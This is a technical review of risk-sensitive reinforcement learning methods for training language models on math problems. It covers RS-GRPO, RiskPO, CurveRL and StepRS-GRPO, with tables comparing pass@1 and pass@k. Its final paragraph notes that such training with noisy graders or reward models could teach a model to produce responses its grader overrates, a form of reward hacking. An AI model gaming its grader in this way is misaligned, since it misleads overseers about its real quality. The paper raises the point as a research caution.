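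In *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks from 12.5% to 16.1% but slightly lowered its pass@64, from 33.8% to 32.6%. Jiang and colleagues found a larger drop with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 11.8% while its pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. Sometimes the drop appears only with many more attempts. GRPO considerably raised the pass@32 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model fell behind its version before GRPO only beyond 256 attempts.

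Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the pretrained model, which already puts most of its probability on a few kinds of solution. Ordinary training mostly reinforces those.

### How RS-GRPO weights prompts

RS-GRPO, their method, differs from GRPO only in its advantage, which compares each response's exp(λr) with the group's average. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove a simpler form for scores of 0 and 1. If a fraction p of the group is correct, the advantage is exactly

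c(p) (rᵢ − p), where c(p) = (exp(λ) − 1) / ( λ (1 + p (exp(λ) − 1)) )

RS-GRPO therefore multiplies the ordinary centered score by a number that depends only on the group's success rate. The table compares this multiplier with GRPO's, which comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

| Correct responses | Plain average | GRPO's division | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 1 | 4.13 | 2.28 | 1.99 |
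| 4 of 16 | 1 | 2.31 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 16 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 12 of 16 | 1 | 2.31 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 15 of 16 | 1 | 4.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

At λ = 2, a prompt with one success in 16 samples gets five times the multiplier of a prompt with 15 successes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is the same for both prompts, so the methods differ most on prompts that the model almost always solves.

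A group's total weight also depends on how mixed its scores are. It is largest when the success rate is 1/(exp(λ/2) + 1), which is 50% for the plain average, 27% at λ = 2 and 2% at λ = 8.

With right-or-wrong scores, every response in a group shares the same multiplier, so RS-GRPO changes only how much each prompt counts. It doesn't favor an unusual correct solution over a common one.

### Escaping the lower peak

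Jiang and colleagues illustrate their idea with a bandit problem with 100 actions and fixed rewards. The rewards have two peaks, at 0.6 and 1.0, and the policy starts concentrated on the lower one. Policies with λ below 4 settled at 0.6, while those with λ of 4 or more reached 1.0.

Moving probability from the 0.6 action to the 1.0 action always raises the average reward, so the average reward has no true second peak here. A softmax policy has one adjustable number per action, and each update changes that number by the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage. The policy gets stuck because a rare action's number barely changes, even if its advantage is large.

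Consider three actions with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, which the policy takes 10%, 89% and 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.544, so the middle action has a small positive advantage. Since the policy takes it so often, its number rises 11 times as much as the best action's number, and the best action loses probability. One exact update with a learning rate of 1 changes the best action's probability by these relative amounts:

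| λ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −3.4% | −1.4% | +0.2% | +3.9% | +10.1% | +5.7% |

Jiang and colleagues prove three lemmas that describe this pattern in general:

1. If some action's reward lies strictly between the worst and the best, there are starting policies from which the ordinary update makes the best action less likely.
2. For any policy and rewards, a large enough λ makes the best action more likely. It suffices that λ is at least log(1/q)/Δ, where q is the best action's probability and Δ is its lead over the second-best reward.
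3. Beyond some value of λ, raising it further makes the improvement smaller.

In the example, the bound in the second lemma is 11.5, although 4 is enough. The third lemma holds because the ratio exp(λr)/M, where M is the average of exp(λr), cannot exceed 1/q, which is 100 here. Once the ratio is close to that limit, a larger λ only shrinks the factor 1/λ in front of it.

The lemmas don't explain the mathematics results, because the first lemma requires an intermediate reward and every score in those experiments was 0 or 1. With such scores, the exact ordinary update of a softmax policy always increases the total probability of the correct answers. The bandit is a better model of tasks with partial credit, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on language models.

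### Results on mathematics problems

They trained five models with 16 responses per prompt and tested them on six sets of competition problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 in percent, with λ = 2 for RS-GRPO.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / **42.0** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | **28.6** / **48.3** |
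| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | **26.4** / **44.5** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | **24.8** / **43.4** |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | **30.3** / **53.1** |

The other two models also did better with RS-GRPO than with GRPO on pass@32. On the 2025 AIME competition, for example, Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.7% instead of 25.0%. But RS-GRPO did not fully restore Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@32 on the MATH500 benchmark, which was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. In separate tests with λ = 8 and up to 1,024 attempts, neither model overtook its original version at high k.

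Methods that optimize pass@k directly did slightly better than RS-GRPO on pass@32 and worse on pass@1. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the DeepMath data, the best of them scored 51.0% on pass@32, compared with 48.3% for RS-GRPO, and 26.2% on pass@1, compared with 28.6% for RS-GRPO.

Five of the six benchmarks contain only 30 or 40 problems, so one extra solved problem moves pass@32 by about 3 points. The table also doesn't show how much results vary across training runs. In testing, the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, which makes their answers less varied and could change pass@k for every method.

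Jiang and colleagues also compared the models on individual problems and found that RS-GRPO did better than GRPO on hard problems but was slightly less reliable on easy ones. On 8% of problems, the GRPO model gave no correct answers while the RS-GRPO model succeeded up to 40% of the time, and the reverse was true on 3%. On another 3%, the GRPO model was always correct while the RS-GRPO model was correct between 60% and 100% of the time, and the reverse was true on 1%.

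### A different path to the same optimum

The KL weight in these experiments was zero. Without a KL penalty, the same policy is best under every monotone risk attitude, provided that the model can represent it. The gain must then come from the path that training takes, or from limits on which policies the model can represent.

The training curves fit this explanation. As λ increased, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, while their average training score rose more slowly. RS-GRPO uses fewer of a model's limited updates on problems the model already solves almost every time, which probably leaves more variety in its answers. Entropy was lowest with the plain average, though it did not rise steadily with λ.

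RS-GRPO uses risk differently from classical methods: its purpose is to help training find better answers, which doesn't require a preference for risk. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) similarly distinguishes objectives that express a preference about uncertain returns from objectives that encourage an agent to try actions whose value it doesn't yet know.

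Running both methods for much longer would test the explanation. If only the path differs, their success rates on the training problems should converge.

### RiskPO and the lower tail

Ren and colleagues argue that training should concentrate on low scores, since these come from problems that the model hasn't mastered. A single right-or-wrong score is of little use for locating this low tail, so they bundle together one response to each of five random questions and add up the five scores to get the bundle's score, R.

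Their objective gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the next 60% and no weight to the top 20%. If a and b are the 20% and 80% quantiles, the resulting advantage simplifies to

−max(b − R, 0) − ω max(a − R, 0)

where ω, set to 0.5, controls the extra weight. Every response in a bundle gets this same advantage. The algorithm tracks a and b with the quantile update used in distributional reinforcement learning. As with RS-GRPO, there is no KL penalty.

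The argument for better exploration concerns entropy. For a small update of a softmax policy (using the natural gradient, which adjusts for how the policy's numbers affect its probabilities), the change in entropy is approximately

−(step size) × covariance of log π(y | x) and the advantage

Rewarding responses that are already likely lowers entropy. Ren and colleagues prove that their objective has a smaller covariance than the plain average, and so preserves more entropy, if the model is especially confident at both ends of the score distribution.

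That assumption is hard to satisfy for a single prompt whose responses are scored right or wrong. It requires the correct responses and the wrong responses each to have an average log-probability at least as high as the overall average, which is possible only if both groups have the same average. The covariance is then zero under either objective. Ren and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing different questions, but the entropy formula applies to the responses to a single prompt.

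RiskPO outperformed DAPO and GRPO when each was used to train a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Average pass@1 on six hard benchmarks was 46.7% with RiskPO, 43.9% with DAPO and 40.4% with GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, RiskPO solved ten problems (33.3%) and DAPO solved eight (26.6%). On easier mathematics, code and geometry problems, RiskPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Its lead over GRPO on the AMC and MATH500 benchmarks widened with the number of attempts.

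Ren and colleagues also trained a risk-seeking version that gave more weight to the highest bundle scores. It learned faster for the first 50 steps, then stalled at 54% on the MATH benchmark, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. Its entropy fell sharply, while the risk-averse version's entropy settled at around 0.2.

### Why opposite tails can favor the same prompts

Jiang and colleagues recommend risk seeking for exploration, and Ren and colleagues recommend risk aversion, but they apply these terms to different distributions. Ren and colleagues emphasize low scores in a pool drawn from many prompts, where the low scores come mostly from hard questions. Jiang and colleagues emphasize high scores among the responses to a single prompt, and if that prompt is hard, a high score marks a rare success. Both approaches therefore try to favor hard prompts.

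For RS-GRPO, one can make this exact. With right-or-wrong scores, the entropic objective for a prompt with success rate p is

(1/λ) log( 1 + p (exp(λ) − 1) )

For positive λ, this function is concave, so each increase in the success rate p adds less than the one before. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that maximizing the average of a function F(p) over prompts weights each prompt's ordinary gradient by the slope F′(p). A concave function is steeper at low p, so it gives hard prompts more weight. Pass@k and log p are both concave. Sun and colleagues obtain the gradient of log p by multiplying the entropic gradient by λ and taking the limit for large λ.

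Suppose one model solves each of two prompts half of the time, and another solves one prompt 10% of the time and the other 90%. Both average 50%, but at λ = 2 the entropic objective averages 0.72 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. An objective that is risk-seeking over responses to each prompt therefore favors even success rates across prompts. CurveRL builds on the same idea by ranking prompts by success rate and giving more weight to those with low rankings. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its average pass@64 was 39.9%, compared with 32.6% for GRPO, and its pass@1 was a percentage point higher.

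RiskPO has the same aim, but its use of random bundles largely prevents it from achieving that aim. If a bundle contains one response to each of five independently drawn questions, the distribution of the bundle's score depends only on the average success rate across all questions. The objective increases with that average, so its exact gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary objective's gradient.

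Suppose questions are bundled in pairs, with thresholds of 1 and 2 and ω = 0.5. Bundle scores of 0, 1 and 2 have advantages of −2.5, −1 and 0. The weight of a question depends on the other question in its bundle, because a correct answer raises the advantage by 1.5 if the other answer is wrong and by 1 if it is right. Because the pairing is random, hard and easy questions get the same weight on average.

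Bundling also doesn't solve the problem of questions the model always fails. The wrong responses to such a question receive different advantages because they are in different bundles, but these differences come from the other questions in those bundles and add noise that averages to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the risk-seeking version, so the gap between the two must come from the size, sign and noise of individual updates. RiskPO's advantages are never positive, so training only pushes to make sampled responses less likely. This offset would cancel in a large enough sample, but with small groups and clipping it can keep entropy higher. Wu and colleagues likewise traced rising entropy mostly to negative advantages. Applying the tail measure to each question's own success rate would favor hard questions more directly.

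### Varying risk while a response takes shape

A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills in several positions at a time, in an order that need not run from left to right. Yu and colleagues adapted RS-GRPO to such models in StepRS-GRPO. Their method makes λ depend on u, the fraction of the current block that is still masked:

λ(u) = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) u, with λ_min = λ_max / 2

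Decisions made when little text is visible therefore get a higher λ. For the SDAR model with 4 billion parameters, λ_max is 1.5. The blocks contain only four tokens, and u returns to 1 at the start of each, so λ doesn't depend on whether a block comes early or late in the solution. If the model reveals tokens one at a time, the first token revealed in a block gets about 26% more weight than the last on a prompt with one success in 16.

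StepRS-GRPO had a higher average pass@k than GRPO without division on all four benchmarks, for both SDAR models and every k from 1 to 64. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 3.9% to 9.6% on pass@1, and its pass@64 rose by about 10 points. The larger model gained 1.2 points on pass@1 and 8.9 points on pass@64.

Most of this improvement comes from risk seeking itself. On the larger model, a constant λ of 1.5 came within 0.5 points of the schedule on pass@1 and within 2.3 points on pass@64. When Yu and colleagues rescaled the advantages to match GRPO's overall size, the gains over GRPO remained, so larger updates don't explain them.

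The evidence has serious gaps. Yu and colleagues chose both the schedules and the training checkpoints by looking at the evaluation results. Their three repeats resampled answers from the same trained models, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs. They did not keep the original run configurations and reconstructed the setup partly from memory. The SDAR runs had no KL penalty, and a smaller model had a weak one toward its own recent policy, not toward a fixed reference.

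### When hard prompts pull the wrong way

Giving hard prompts more weight can lower single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that all prompts share. For any one prompt, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction, but an update that helps one prompt can hurt another.

Suppose a small update raises the success rate of nine easy prompts by 1 unit each and lowers that of one hard prompt by 1 unit. The easy prompts succeed 90% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. Under the plain average, the gain outweighs the loss by 9 to 1. RS-GRPO at λ = 2 gives each easy prompt a weight of 0.47 and the hard one 2.42, so the gain still outweighs the loss, by 4.3 to 2.4. Pass@8 gives the easy prompts almost no weight and the hard one 5.6, so training moves the model in the opposite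 direction and lowers average accuracy.

When Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 points over five runs and pass@1 fell by 2.40 points. The gradients of pass@8 and pass@1 were almost at right angles at first, and the angle between them widened during training. The drop in pass@1 matters wherever users see only one answer or can't reliably pick the best of several.

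The example suggests why a moderate λ may preserve pass@1 better than direct pass@k training, but pass@1 can still fall. RS-GRPO lowered it from 80.2% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500. The right λ is also hard to predict. The bandit needed a λ of at least 4, while 2 worked best on mathematics, and in the diffusion experiments the best constant changed with the benchmark and the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues tried lowering λ during training, switching to the plain average partway through, and using a larger λ on harder prompts. None of these beat a fixed λ of 2 on pass@1.

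These language models all have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests use math problems whose answers a program can check. Scoring errors could do more damage on other tasks. Risk-seeking training makes wrongly accepted responses count for more and wrongly rejected ones count for less. If a checker wrongly accepts one of 16 failed responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.14 at λ = 2, compared with 0.94 under the plain average. If it wrongly rejects one of 16 correct responses, the penalty is 0.43 instead of 0.94.

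Reward models make the problem worse because their scores are not capped at 1. Suppose 15 of 16 responses score 10, and a scoring error of 2 points lifts the other, which is equally good, to 12. An error of that size is typical of the disagreement that Banerjee and colleagues found between reward models. At λ = 2, the overrated response gets an advantage of 5.8, compared with 1.9 under the plain average. A model trained this way could learn to produce responses that its grader overrates, and an improvement in pass@k measured with the same grader would not reveal this.
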